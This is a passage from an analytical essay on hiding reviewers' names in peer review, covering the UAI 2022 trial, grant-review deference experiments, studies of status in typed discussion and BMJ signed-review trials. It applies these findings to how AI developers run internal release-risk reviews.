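For example, an invented paper might get a 7 from a professor, a 5 from a postdoc and a 3 from a doctoral student on UAI's scale from 1 to 10, where 4 is a borderline reject and 5 a borderline accept. If the meta-reviewer accepts the paper, the professor's score is closest to the decision and beta is 1. If the meta-reviewer rejects it, the student's score is closest and beta is −1. If the postdoc had also given the paper a 7, acceptance would match a senior and a junior reviewer equally, and beta would be 0.

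Averaging beta over many papers shows which rank the decisions tended to match. Reviewers gave their initial scores before the organisers told them whether their discussion would be anonymous, so hiding names cannot have affected those scores.

| Whose initial score was closest to the decision | Anonymous group | Named group |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers only (beta = 1) | 96 of 242 (40%) | 122 of 242 (50%) |
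| Senior and junior reviewers tied (beta = 0) | 76 of 242 (31%) | 60 of 242 (25%) |
| Junior reviewers only (beta = −1) | 70 of 242 (29%) | 60 of 242 (25%) |
| Average beta | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The difference between the averages had a p-value of 0.04. Acceptance rates hardly differed. Of these papers, 37 percent were accepted in the anonymous group and 39 percent in the named group (p = 0.71). Across all papers, the rates were 36 and 37 percent (p = 0.86). Hiding names didn't make the panels noticeably harsher or more lenient. It may have changed which papers were accepted, but nobody knows whether the anonymous group chose better ones.

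The anonymous group had 26 fewer decisions that matched senior reviewers alone, 16 more ties, and 10 more decisions that matched junior reviewers alone. An increase of 10 is well within what chance would produce. So there is some evidence that senior reviewers prevailed less often in the anonymous group, but very little that a junior reviewer alone prevailed more often.

The average beta would be above zero even if rank had no influence. Senior reviewers held about 60 percent of the places in the trial, so a decision that followed a randomly chosen reviewer would match a senior one more often than a junior one. A rough calculation for panels of three or four puts this baseline at about 0.1 or slightly less, close to the anonymous group's 0.11. Taken at face value, the influence of seniority nearly disappeared when reviewers were anonymous, but the trial was too small to establish this.

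The meta-reviewers knew the reviewers' names in both groups, which helps narrow down the cause. If they had simply sided with the professors they recognised, beta would have been high in both groups. The difference, if real, therefore probably arose from what the reviewers did in the discussion. Junior reviewers may have changed their scores to match a senior colleague's, or dropped an objection. Rastogi and colleagues published no figures on who changed their scores, so it is hard to say which. Senior reviewers in the named group also wrote fewer posts but got their way more often. Their visible titles may have reduced their need to argue, but the trial did not test this.

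Beta is a crude measure because it doesn't reflect how far apart the scores were, and it treats one reviewer as having prevailed even when both wanted the same outcome. If a professor gives a paper 7, a student gives it 6 and the meta-reviewer accepts it, beta is 1, although the student also wanted it accepted. Cases like this probably don't favour either group, but they add noise that makes a real effect harder to detect.

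Rastogi and colleagues found that senior reviewers had more influence when names were visible. They call this influence "undue", but their data don't establish that, since seniors who prevail more often may also be right more often.

### Politeness

Some conference organisers fear that reviewers will be rude if they are anonymous to each other. Rastogi and colleagues had a language model rate every post from 1 (highly impolite) to 5 (highly polite). They used Vicuna 13B, an open model they could run on their own computers, because the posts were confidential and commercial services would have recorded them.

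The model's instructions included three rated examples. "Please elaborate on how you end up in this mess" was rated 1, a remark that a comparison "seems quite inadequate" was rated 3, and a mild request to mention an appendix was rated 5. Since the order of the examples might affect the model's ratings, the team ran each of the six possible orders ten times and averaged the 60 ratings for each post.

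Posts in the anonymous group averaged 3.73 for politeness, and those in the named group averaged 3.71. Junior reviewers were slightly more polite than senior ones in both groups, by 0.11 points. Because seniors wrote a different number of posts in the two groups, Rastogi and colleagues compared anonymous and named posts only within the same seniority level. The difference between the groups was still far from significant (p = 0.72).

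The model's ratings were not very repeatable. When the team gave it the same prompt twice, its two ratings correlated at only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect consistency. But averaging removes most of this noise, so two averages of 60 ratings each should correlate at about 0.98. A bigger concern is whether the model and a human reader would agree on what is rude. Rastogi and colleagues relied on earlier work that had checked a different model, ChatGPT, against human judgments, and they accept that another scoring method might give a different answer.

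The politeness scores offer weak evidence about candour. The example rated 3 is an ordinary critical sentence, so bluntly critical posts should score lower than other posts. If hiding names had led to much more blunt criticism, the average score would probably have dropped. In the student experiments, anonymous groups made many more critical remarks than named ones, but the politeness scores show no sign of a similar increase here. However, reviewers may have become more critical while staying courteous, and the meta-reviewer could see who was being rude in both conditions.

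### What reviewers reported

After the conference, the organisers sent reviewers an anonymous survey. Only 132 (22.8 percent) replied, 68 from the anonymous group and 64 from the named group. They rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Anonymous group | Named group | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt comfortable expressing my own opinion | 3.85 | 4.10 | 0.33 |
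| Other reviewers took my opinion seriously | 3.56 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| I could understand other reviewers' opinions | 4.03 | 4.06 | 0.96 |
| Discussions were polite and professional | 4.13 | 4.27 | 0.97 |
| Other reviewers were responsible and put in effort | 3.37 | 3.17 | 0.73 |

Of the five statements, the one about comfort comes closest to measuring candour, because it mentioned disagreeing with other reviewers. Reviewers whose names were hidden felt, if anything, slightly less comfortable. This is the opposite of what advocates of anonymity would expect, although the difference is not significant.

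The published p-value for comfort is probably about twice what it should be. According to the preprint's appendix, the team used a statistic that already counts gaps in either direction, then doubled the probability to account for both directions. If the analysis followed that formula, a standard test would give about 0.17. That would still be weak evidence of a difference, especially since comfort was one of five questions.

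The survey can't show whether junior reviewers felt more comfortable, because Rastogi and colleagues did not publish the answers by rank. An improvement for 30 nervous students could easily be hidden by an average that includes professors who were never nervous. More than three quarters of reviewers also didn't reply, and students who found the discussion intimidating might have been less likely than most to respond.

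The survey also asked whether reviewers' names should generally be visible to one another. The 159 people who answered, including 35 meta-reviewers, used a scale from −2 (strongly prefer showing names) to 2 (strongly prefer hiding them). The average was 0.35, a mild preference for hiding names, and lay a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference (Cohen's d = 0.25).

The 95 percent confidence interval for this average should be about 0.14 to 0.56, so the preference for anonymity among those who replied is small but fairly clear. The paper instead prints an interval of −2.36 to 3.08, which is wider than the scale itself and describes the spread of individual answers. The preference came mostly from reviewers who had just been through an anonymous discussion, while meta-reviewers and reviewers from the named group were more evenly divided. People may have learned to like anonymity by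 trying it, or they may tend to prefer whatever they did last.

When the survey asked what should matter most in choosing a policy, respondents rated reviewers' feeling of safety in expressing opinions highest, at an average of 4.56 out of 6. The question specifically mentioned reviewers who are junior or from underrepresented communities. Protection from bias based on identity came second, at 4.44, and politeness came last, at 3.16. The trial measured politeness on every post, but its only evidence on reviewers' top concern is one question about comfort, which about a fifth of them answered.

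Of 167 respondents, 12 (7 percent) reported that they had at some point experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names. Only one of the 12 said it happened at UAI 2022. Some described a reviewer leaking colleagues' names to a paper's authors, or pressure to review in a certain way. Two described renowned researchers using their stature to sway a discussion, which is closer to the problem a junior employee might face, though Rastogi and colleagues doubt that it counts as dishonest. The 7 percent figure covers people's whole careers and doesn't compare the two groups, so it can't be used to estimate how much dishonesty hiding names would prevent. A few respondents wanted a compromise in which reviewers learn each other's names after the discussion ends.

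### How strong the seniority result is

Rastogi and colleagues concluded that small but significant differences favoured anonymity. Of their comparisons between the two groups, only the one on the influence of seniority has a p-value below 0.05, at 0.04. The trial's case for anonymity therefore depends heavily on that one result.

Rastogi and colleagues asked seven questions and did not adjust the main results for the number of tests. They used significance tests to compare the groups on four of the seven. If hiding names had no effect on any of those four outcomes, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 15 percent chance of at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which raises 0.04 to 0.16 for four tests and 0.28 for seven. That correction is strict, and seniority influence was a natural thing to test,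 since it is one of the main reasons people give for hiding names. But they did not identify it in the published paper as a main outcome chosen in advance.

The trial was also too small to measure an effect of this size precisely. The averages of 0.26 and 0.11 differ by 0.149, with a standard error of about 0.075. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance from one trial to the next. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.30, so the true effect could be negligible or twice what the trial found.

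A trial's power is its chance of getting a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. With a standard error of 0.075, a difference has to reach about 0.147 to count as significant. If the true difference were exactly the 0.149 that Rastogi and colleagues found, an identical rerun of the conference would have about a 50 percent chance of missing significance, even though the effect was real. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, the organisers would have needed about 480 papers with mixed panels in each group, twice as many as they had.

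Low power also means that statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. If the true difference were 0.075, half of what the trial found, a trial of this size would detect it only about 17 percent of the time. To be significant, an estimate would have to be at least 0.147, roughly double the true difference. The real effect is therefore probably smaller than the trial's estimate.

The estimate is also probably somewhat high because the two groups had different mixes of ranks. Senior reviewers made up 63 percent of the pairings in the named group and 60 percent in the anonymous group, which raises beta in the named group regardless of anyone's influence. If reviewers were assigned to papers roughly at random, this would account for 0.02 to 0.04 of the 0.149. Subtracting 0.03 leaves about 0.12, with a p-value of around 0.11. This correction is rough, and the original p-value already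 partly allows for an unlucky split, but even a small correction can move the result across the conventional threshold for significance.

One check, however, supports the finding. *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, a 2025 conference abstract by Rastogi, Song and colleagues, describes a simpler measure, the share of papers on which the reviewer closest to the decision was senior. Based on the published counts of decisions that matched senior reviewers alone, that share was 50 percent with names visible and 40 percent with names hidden (p-value about 0.02). So the finding doesn't depend on how beta handles ties, though it would still fail the strict correction for four tests.

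Outsiders can't settle these doubts because they don't have the data to adjust for the mix of ranks, allow for talkative reviewers or read the posts to see who disagreed with whom. Rastogi and colleagues state that they cannot share the data in any form, because reviewers wrote in confidence and even records without names might reveal who had reviewed what. This is reasonable, and a company that ran a similar trial on its own staff would probably do the same.

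### No replication so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no replication or published critique of the trial. Journals have run trials in which reviewers sign their reviews, but those trials address a different question because they reveal reviewers' names to authors.

Conferences have acted on the result even though the evidence is weak. Rastogi and colleagues reported in their 2025 abstract that later computer science conferences had drawn on the findings and leaned more towards anonymous discussion. UAI now hides reviewers' identities from one another, though the meta-reviewers assigned to their papers can see them, according to its *Instructions for Reviewers and Area Chairs* (2026). This choice is defensible because hiding names takes a conference little effort and the trial found no clear harm. However, it makes a second trial less likely, because the organisers would have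 to start showing names again on some papers.

A later survey offers a little indirect evidence on whether junior researchers are more afraid of being identified. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 35 percent of respondents agreed that they would fear being identified as the reviewer if a conference might publish their reviews, and about 45 percent disagreed. Seniority had no apparent link to this fear among the 1,799 respondents whose answers the survey broke down by career stage. This fits with the 2022 trial, where juniors posted no less than seniors under their own names. But the survey asked about published reviews, and a student might not mind strangers guessing her identity but still dread disagreeing with a particular professor.

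A larger trial is possible. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a permissive or a conservative policy on using AI to write reviews. The published test statistics suggest that the comparison covered at least five thousand papers, roughly ten times the number of mixed-panel papers in the UAI analysis. If a conference that size instead randomised whether reviewers could see each other's names, and published posts and score changes by rank, it could show whether junior reviewers behave differently when nobody on the panel knows who they are.

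## Why decisions follow senior people, and whether that is a fault

Decisions at the 2022 conference matched senior reviewers' initial scores more often when reviewers could see each other's names. The trial supports other explanations for this better than the obvious one, that junior reviewers were too nervous to speak. Senior people may also prevail more often because they are right more often, so it isn't clear that their extra influence was a fault.

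### Silence, yielding and discounting

Suppose an analyst thinks a determined attacker could get around a model's safeguards, and a director on the same panel disagrees. The director's view can prevail because the analyst says nothing (silence), because she raises the objection but drops it when the director pushes back (yielding), or because she stands by it but her colleagues give it little weight due to her rank (discounting). Silence leaves a candour gap, and so does yielding unless the director has persuaded her. Discounting leaves no candour gap because she has already told the panel what she thinks, so encouraging her to speak up would not help.

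Silence among junior reviewers is a poor explanation for the 2022 result, because Rastogi and colleagues found that they posted about equally often whether names were hidden or visible. But a student might still have posted about notation while avoiding a disagreement with a professor over the proof.

Yielding to senior people fits better, because a student could post as often under her own name as she would anonymously and still give way more often. This remains a guess without published figures on who changed their scores.

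The meta-reviewers saw names in both groups, so their discounting of junior reviewers can't easily explain the difference between the groups. But fellow reviewers saw names in only one group. A professor might dismiss an objection from a student but take the same objection seriously from an anonymous reviewer who could be another professor. If so, hiding names may have worked entirely by changing how senior reviewers listened, without making junior reviewers any more candid.

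The meta-reviewers may have favoured professors in both groups, but the trial can't show how much, because nobody hid names from them. A chief executive who knows who wrote each comment could likewise discount those from junior staff, and hiding names within the panel wouldn't prevent that.

### People yield even when names are hidden

The most direct evidence on yielding comes from the grant-review experiment in *Social Influence among Experts*. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to judge 47 short research proposals. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, then saw an invented range of scores, such as 2 to 5, supposedly from other reviewers. The range was always entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score, which the reviewer could then revise. Reviewers did not know who the others were, and only the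 staff running the competition could see what they did.

In 393 reviews, expert reviewers saw invented scores with no names or arguments attached. They revised their own scores in 47 percent of these reviews, usually by one point and almost always towards the invented range. In 30 control reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none revised them. Because reviewers yielded to scores without names, a panel that hides names should still expect plenty of yielding.

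Much of this deference may be sensible, because if several experts all disagree with you in the same direction, you have probably missed something. Misha Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that it is generally good to take other opinions into account, but that he was worried that some groups revised their opinions more than others.

The most-cited tenth of reviewers were about 26 percentage points less likely to revise their scores than the less-cited half, after the researchers allowed for career stage, confidence and other differences. Women were about 13 points more likely to revise than men, and the gap was wider in subfields with few women. But before seeing the invented scores, men and women had reported similar confidence and expertise, and confidence did not differ by status. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that people compare themselves with the colleagues they imagine gave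 the other scores.

This limits what anonymity can do for junior staff. An analyst still knows she is junior when her name is hidden, and she may assume whoever disagrees with her is senior. The evidence is indirect, though. The researchers couldn't randomise status, and most of the participants held professorships of some kind, and none was much like a first-year analyst. The experiment also had no group with visible names, so it can't show how much more people yield when they can see who disagrees.

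Reviewers who gave a very low score (1 or 2) revised it 24 percent of the time, against 64 percent for those who gave a very high one (7 or 8). That looks encouraging for safety reviews, where the doubters are the low scorers. But the low scorers always saw higher scores and the high scorers always saw lower ones, so we can't tell whether the difference came from the direction of the pressure or from the kind of reviewer or proposal behind an extreme score. Among reviewers who scored in the middle, whom the researchers randomly showed higher or lower scores, the two revision rates were 48 and 50 percent. Perhaps critics keep their scores because they have found a specific flaw that other reviewers' scores don't address. A junior reviewer with a vague unease might change their score much more easily.

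*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) reports a similar pattern among newcomers to conference reviewing. Novices at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wrote longer reviews than the regular reviewers, took a more active part in discussions and updated their reviews more often. They may have made more updates because they gave way to other reviewers or because they were more diligent, so newcomers who take an active part in discussions do not necessarily hold to their own opinions.

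### Whether the first speaker steers the discussion

Senior people often speak first in meetings, so some of their influence might come from speaking first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested for such an effect at ICML 2020 in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020).

They selected 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 of these, they asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion, and for 789 they asked the reviewer with the lowest. They later asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in, so that the same kinds of people would take part in both groups. Reviewers did not know about the experiment, and many ignored the request. Even so, the reviewer with the highest score opened the discussion on 53 percent of papers in the first group, compared with 9 percent in the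 second.

Opening speakers did not detectably pull the panel towards their own view. The conference accepted 21 percent of the papers where a favourable reviewer was asked to open the discussion, and 25 percent of those where a critical reviewer was asked (p = 0.12). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher for the favourable group, so asking a favourable reviewer to open probably raised the acceptance rate by no more than about 1 point. For some papers the request didn't change who opened. Adjusting for this, having a favourable reviewer actually speak first probably raised the rate by no more than roughly 2 points.

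Stelmakh and colleagues also found that reviewers moved towards the average of the initial scores regardless of who opened the discussion, so disagreement shrank while the average hardly changed. That agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues describe three experiments on grant review in which separate panels agreed with one another less after discussion than individual reviewers had beforehand. If discussion reliably led panels to the right answer, different panels should have agreed more after it.

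The ICML trial did not vary rank, since the organisers chose who spoke first by score. But its null result makes speaking order an unlikely explanation for senior influence at conferences, where everyone has already written down a view. Older laboratory experiments found that the first proposal predicted the group's decision, but in most of them the first speakers were self-selected and may have been more forceful anyway. Stelmakh and colleagues cite one experiment that also picked first speakers at random, and those speakers had much less influence. A company meeting where a director opens and nobody has written anything beforehand is more like the older experiments than the ICML trial, so the null result gives little reason to rule out an effect of speaking order there.

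### Rank in typed discussion

Conference reviewers type their comments, and staff commenting on a draft report may too. Some early research suggested that typing alone would equalize the influence of senior and junior people, even with names visible.

*The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) compared face-to-face meetings with email in groups of one high-status member and three low-status members. In the meetings, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a particular decision. Members who argued first there had more influence. By email, low-status members also took the lead, and participation and influence were more equal.

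In three experiments on mixed-status groups, Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995, *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information*) found that status differences persisted whether members typed or talked face to face. They suggest that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, matter more than the medium.

One likely reason for the conflict is the make-up of the groups. Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008) point out in *Interpersonal Sensitivity in Computer-Mediated and Face-to-Face Conversations* that each of Dubrovsky's groups had only one high-status member, so the effect of rank could not be separated from the effect of being in a minority. Weisband and colleagues separated the two, in one experiment by using groups of two graduate students and one undergraduate, and found that rank had a stronger effect on decisions.

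Equal participation in typed discussion can also be misleading. Everyone can type at once, whereas only one person can talk at a time in a meeting, so low-status members may contribute more just because nobody is interrupting them. Boucher and colleagues list several other studies in which rank still mattered in typed discussion, including one where doctors contributed more than lower-ranking hospital staff. In their own experiments, pairs settled into more distinct dominant and subordinate roles when typing than when talking.

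The evidence from an actual company is thin. *Group Support Systems, Power, and Influence in an Organization* reports interviews with 15 managers and other staff at a US software firm, who thought group support systems had evened out influence. They may be right, but the researchers chose the interviewees deliberately, and people may notice more colleagues contributing without noticing whose advice the managers follow.

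Moving a review from a meeting room to a shared document probably does not remove the effect of rank if names stay visible. If Weisband and colleagues are right about labels, removing the labels should reduce that effect more. The 2022 trial is consistent with this, because both groups typed and only the visibility of names differed.

One experiment suggests that even a meaningless sign of status can give someone more influence. *The effects of a "distinct window" screen design* (1995) describes groups of peers who discussed problems on a screen with one distinctive window, meant to suggest high status, and two ordinary ones. The researchers randomly assigned people to windows, yet those in the distinctive window had more influence on the group's decisions. They knew no more than anyone else, so their extra influence was unearned, at least in this case.

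### The case for deferring to senior people

Real job titles usually carry more information than a window on a screen, and hiding names hides that information. A director may have seen twenty releases and remember which alarming test results turned out to be harmless. In Dubrovsky's face-to-face groups, the high-status member's advantage was pronounced exactly when that person's expertise was relevant to the task, which suggests that people were responding partly to knowledge.

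A small calculation shows how much that could reduce accuracy. Suppose a senior and a junior reviewer each estimate how many attacks out of 100 will get past a safeguard. Both are right on average, but any single estimate may be too high or too low. The variance, which is the average squared error, is 1 for the senior and 2 for the junior. Their errors are independent, so knowing one reviewer's error doesn't help predict the other's.

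If the decision-maker gives the senior's estimate a weight of w and the junior's the rest, the combined estimate has an average squared error of

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 2.

This is smallest when w is two thirds, which gives 4/9 + 2/9, or 0.67. A decision-maker who doesn't know anyone's rank might use equal weights, which give 0.75. Following the senior alone gives 1.0.

Rank therefore carries useful information, since ignoring it raises the error from 0.67 to 0.75. But ignoring the junior raises it to 1.0, an increase four times as large. The error is 0.75 when the senior's weight is either one half or five sixths. If the weight is between those two, the panel does better than it would with equal weights, and hiding rank makes its estimate worse. If the weight is more than five sixths, the panel defers so much that it would do better not knowing who was senior.

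Whether following the senior is a fault also depends on how much more accurate the senior is. Weighting the two judgments equally beats following the senior alone unless the junior's variance is more than three times the senior's. It could easily be higher than that for a new graduate commenting on an unfamiliar weapon risk. Among experienced researchers, rank may be a much weaker guide to accuracy. In the grant experiment, how highly cited reviewers were had almost no correlation (0.06) with how far their scores were from the other reviewers' average. That average is only a rough stand-in for the truth, since all the reviewers might share a mistake.

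Uchida (2025) offers a better test, although it concerns the rank of authors. At an international academic conference, Uchida randomly assigned each of 657 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Hiding names reduced the gaps in scores and acceptances between students and others, and between institutions of different rank. Five years later, citations and publication records showed that the papers chosen without names were of comparable quality to those chosen with names. If reviewers could have learned much from the authors' rank that they could not learn from the papers, hiding it should have led to worse choices. The result is more striking because citations probably favour well-known authors too. However, the reviewers could read each paper in full, whereas a short comment on a safety report gives a reader less to judge.

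### When senior people share a bias, or the junior ran the test

In the calculation, the senior reviewer was assumed to be right on average. But senior people at a developer may share a bias towards shipping, perhaps because they have promised customers a release date or because the company's earlier releases went well. Suppose this bias makes the senior underestimate the number of successful attacks by 1, on top of the random misses, and the junior doesn't have it. The senior's average squared error is then 1 + 1² = 2, the same as the junior's. Equal weights are now best, so knowing who is senior no longer helps.

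| Situation | Best weighting | Equal weights | Senior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior more accurate, no bias | 0.67, with 2/3 of the weight on the senior | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Senior also underestimates by 1 | 1.00, with 1/2 on the senior | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Junior ran the evaluation: junior's variance 1, senior's 2 | 0.67, with 1/3 on the senior | 0.75 | 2.00 |

A shared bias does more damage on a panel made up mostly of senior people, because averaging cancels out their random errors but not the bias. Take four seniors, each with a variance of 1, and one junior with a variance of 2. If nobody is biased, the seniors' average has a mean squared error of 0.25, and the junior should get about 11 percent of the weight. If all four seniors underestimate by 1, their average has a mean squared error of 1.25, and the junior should get about 38 percent. Weighting everyone equally would give the junior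 20 percent. A decision-maker who knew about the bias could add 1 to the seniors' estimate and keep the benefit of their experience, but people rarely know that their colleagues share a bias, let alone how large it is.

Junior staff can be biased too. Someone who joined the company because she fears AI catastrophe might overestimate every risk, and the same arithmetic would then give her seniors more weight. If junior and senior staff are biased in the same direction, no choice of weights will remove the bias.

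The last row of the table covers a common case. The person who ran an evaluation may be junior, but she has read the transcripts and knows which runs crashed, while the director has read a summary. The junior person then knows more than the senior one, and following the senior alone triples the error, from 0.67 to 2.0. Hiding names isn't ideal here either, since it also hides that she ran the test.

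All of this depends on the errors being independent. Teplitskiy and colleagues give a general formula that allows for correlated errors. The best weight on the senior's estimate is

(V − C) / (U + V − 2C),

where U is the senior's variance, V is the junior's, and C is their covariance, which measures how far their errors move together. With U = 1, V = 2 and C = 0, this gives two thirds, as before. With C = 1, a correlation of about 0.7, it gives 1. The junior's estimate then adds nothing, and equal weights (1.25) do worse than following the senior alone (1.0).

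Errors might become this correlated if the junior learned everything she knows about the safeguard from the director, or if she has already deferred to the director's estimate. If she privately thinks 9 attacks will get through, hears the director say 3 and tells the panel 4, the decision-maker sees two estimates that seem to support each other, even though hers is mostly based on the director's. Adding junior people to a panel therefore does little good if they form their estimates after hearing from the senior ones.

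### What would have to be true of a release review

Reducing senior people's influence can improve a panel's decisions only if the panel was giving them more weight than their accuracy justifies. The 2022 trial can't show whether conference panels did this.

The excess is probably greatest on questions of judgment. *Reducing Status Effects with Computer-Mediated Communication*, by Tan, Wei and colleagues, reports matching experiments in Singapore and the United States. Status had more influence in groups working on preference tasks, which have no correct answer, than in groups working on problems that do have one. A release review involves both kinds of question. Staff can rerun a test to see whether a safeguard blocks a particular attack, but no test can settle whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Rank is therefore likely to have more influence on the second question, where it is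 also harder to check whether senior people have better judgment.

Junior people must also know something their seniors don't, or make different mistakes. This is plausible at an AI developer, where junior staff may run many of the tests. It is less plausible if they write drafts to a manager's instructions and have learned not to form their own views.

A panel that stops relying on rank also needs a better way to judge comments. If names disappear and the decision-maker can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, the most forceful or longest comment may win. Weighted averages are also a poor guide, because many of the most useful comments are facts, not estimates. If an engineer says that a test ran on an outdated version of the model and the director denies it, someone should check the version number rather than give her claim a third of the weight and the director's two thirds. For claims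 like this, rank should matter only in deciding what to check first when there isn't time to check everything.

A company could test whether its senior staff's opinions deserve the weight they get. For example, everyone on the panel could privately predict how many attacks will succeed before outside testers attack a safeguard. After a few dozen such predictions, the company could compare the errors of senior and junior staff, check whether both groups tend to err in the same direction, and estimate how much weight each should have had. This would be much harder for catastrophic risks, which produce almost no outcomes to score, and people who predict test results well may not be equally good at judging dangers that nobody has seen. But if senior staff were no more accurate on the questions the company can check, it would have little reason to assume they are more accurate on the rest.

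## Whom a name is hidden from, and how well it stays hidden

When a company takes an engineer's name off her comment on a draft risk report, four groups might still learn who wrote it: the other commenters, the executives who decide on the release, the team that built the model or wrote the draft, and the public. The company can hide her name from some of these groups and show it to others. Staff who hear only that comments are "anonymous" can't tell which groups the promise covers.

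### The 2022 trial varied one audience

The 2022 trial varied only whether reviewers could see each other's names. In both groups, meta-reviewers could see the reviewers' names and the papers' authors could not.

A junior employee may have more to fear from the decision-maker and the team under review, whose access to reviewers' names did not vary in that trial, than from fellow panel members. The decision-maker may be her manager's manager. The team may include people she will work with on the next model, and her comment could delay a launch they have spent a year preparing. Hiding her name from fellow panel members does not protect her from the decision-maker or the team. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what junior reviewers would do if nobody with power over them could see their names.

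Inside a company, one person can also belong to several audiences. Suppose a director leads the team that built the model, sits on the panel and has a say in promotions. Peer anonymity protects a junior analyst from him only if nobody who can see the names shares them with him. If he is also the decision-maker, peer anonymity may not protect her at all.

Medical journals have run trials of hiding reviewers' names from two of the other audiences, the authors under review and the public. None of the trials below hid the names from the editor, who picks the reviewers and decides what to publish. The editor is the closest thing in publishing to a boss, so these trials leave out the audience that may matter most to junior staff.

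### Trials of signed reviews

Medical journals have traditionally let reviewers see the authors' names while hiding the reviewers' names from the authors. Some editors thought this unfair, and those at the BMJ, a general medical journal, ran a series of trials in which some reviewers had to reveal their names to the authors.

In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. They asked some to sign their reports and others to leave them unsigned. The 221 who sent reports commented on an average of two weaknesses each, and signing made no clear difference. Most of them had probably missed most of the weaknesses, so any difference in candour would have been hard to detect.

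van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, used real submissions. They paired two reviewers on each of 125 papers and randomly chose which of the two would have to agree to let the authors learn their name. Editors then rated the reviews without knowing which reviewers had agreed to be named. They used a five-point scale that covers such things as whether the reviewer discussed the methods and gave evidence for criticisms.

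A British psychiatry journal ran a similar trial, published in 2000. Its editor asked 322 reviewers to take part, and 245 agreed. The journal randomly assigned each of their reviews to be signed or unsigned, and asked reviewers to put everything in the report instead of adding private remarks for the editor. That request matters because a reviewer who can write privately to the editor may be frank there and gentle with the authors.

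In the last trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) compared reviewers whose signed reports would go only to the manuscript's authors with reviewers who were told that their signed reports might also appear on the BMJ's website. The manuscript's authors would see the reviewer's name in both groups, so the trial tested the effect of adding the public as a possible audience.

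| Trial | Who would learn the name | Reviews analysed | Quality | Recommendation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn | Authors | 221 | Weaknesses reported, of 8: 1.7 and 1.8 in the signed groups, 2.1 and 1.9 in the unsigned | No significant effect of signing | No significant effect of signing |
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 1999 | Authors | 226 | 3.09 named, 3.06 anonymous | Anonymous reviewers recommended rejection 48% of the time, 8 points more than named ones (p = 0.30) | 35% named, 23% anonymous |
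| Psychiatry journal, 2000 | Authors | About 355 | 3.35 named, 3.14 anonymous (p = 0.02) | Rejection: 18% named, 33% anonymous (p < 0.01) | Before assignment, so not comparable |
| van Rooyen and colleagues, 2010 | The public as well as the authors | 471 | Difference of 0.04, not significant | Acceptance: 62% with possible posting, 57% without (not significant) | 55%, before assignment, so not comparable |

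The psychiatry result is the most striking, and it is easy to misread in secondary accounts. *Making Reviewers Visible* (Godlee, 2002) correctly reports that signed reviewers were more favourable, but its table presents 33 and 18 percent as rates of recommending acceptance. These are rejection rates: anonymous reviewers recommended rejection 33 percent of the time, and signed reviewers 18 percent.

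*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the trials of named reviewing in biomedical journals. Naming reviewers raised the quality of their reports by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). That is roughly a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, and the BMJ's researchers had decided that a difference smaller than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

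The effect on recommendations was larger, with a pooled odds ratio of 0.56 for recommending rejection. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40 percent of papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 27 percent. The confidence interval is wide (0.33 to 0.94, or 18 to 38 percent in this example), and the results varied a good deal between trials. These trials still give better evidence that anonymity changes reviewers' verdicts than the 2022 trial, in which hiding names from fellow reviewers left acceptance rates almost the same.

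Perhaps the audience explains this. A recommendation to reject disappoints the authors much more than it disappoints the other reviewers, so a reviewer's name might matter more when the authors can see it. Bruce and colleagues found no evidence that the effect depended on whether authors or only fellow reviewers saw the names. But just one of the trials they pooled on recommendations, with 156 reviews at an Indian medical journal, showed names only to a fellow reviewer, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Those journal reviewers were also in a different position from members of a conference panel, who argue with one another before a decision.

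It is unclear whether the extra rejections were more candid. Anonymous reviewers may have stated doubts that named reviewers withheld, or they may have dismissed papers too quickly because nobody would hold them to account. The psychiatry trial gives some support to both readings. Its signed reviews scored slightly higher for courtesy (4.51 against 4.27 out of 5), which fits named reviewers softening their criticism. But reviewers also spent longer on signed reviews (2.05 hours against 1.65), so some may have found good reasons to be more favourable. Nobody asked the reviewers what they privately thought, and the rating scale didn't measure whether their criticisms were correct.

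Public exposure seems to have had less effect, at least on people whose names the authors already knew. In the 2010 trial, reviewers who knew that their reports might go online spent 25 minutes longer on them, but the quality of the reports and their recommendations did not clearly change. A company that publishes its reviewers' names might get more carefully worded comments but not better ones.

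### Nobody seems to have looked at rank

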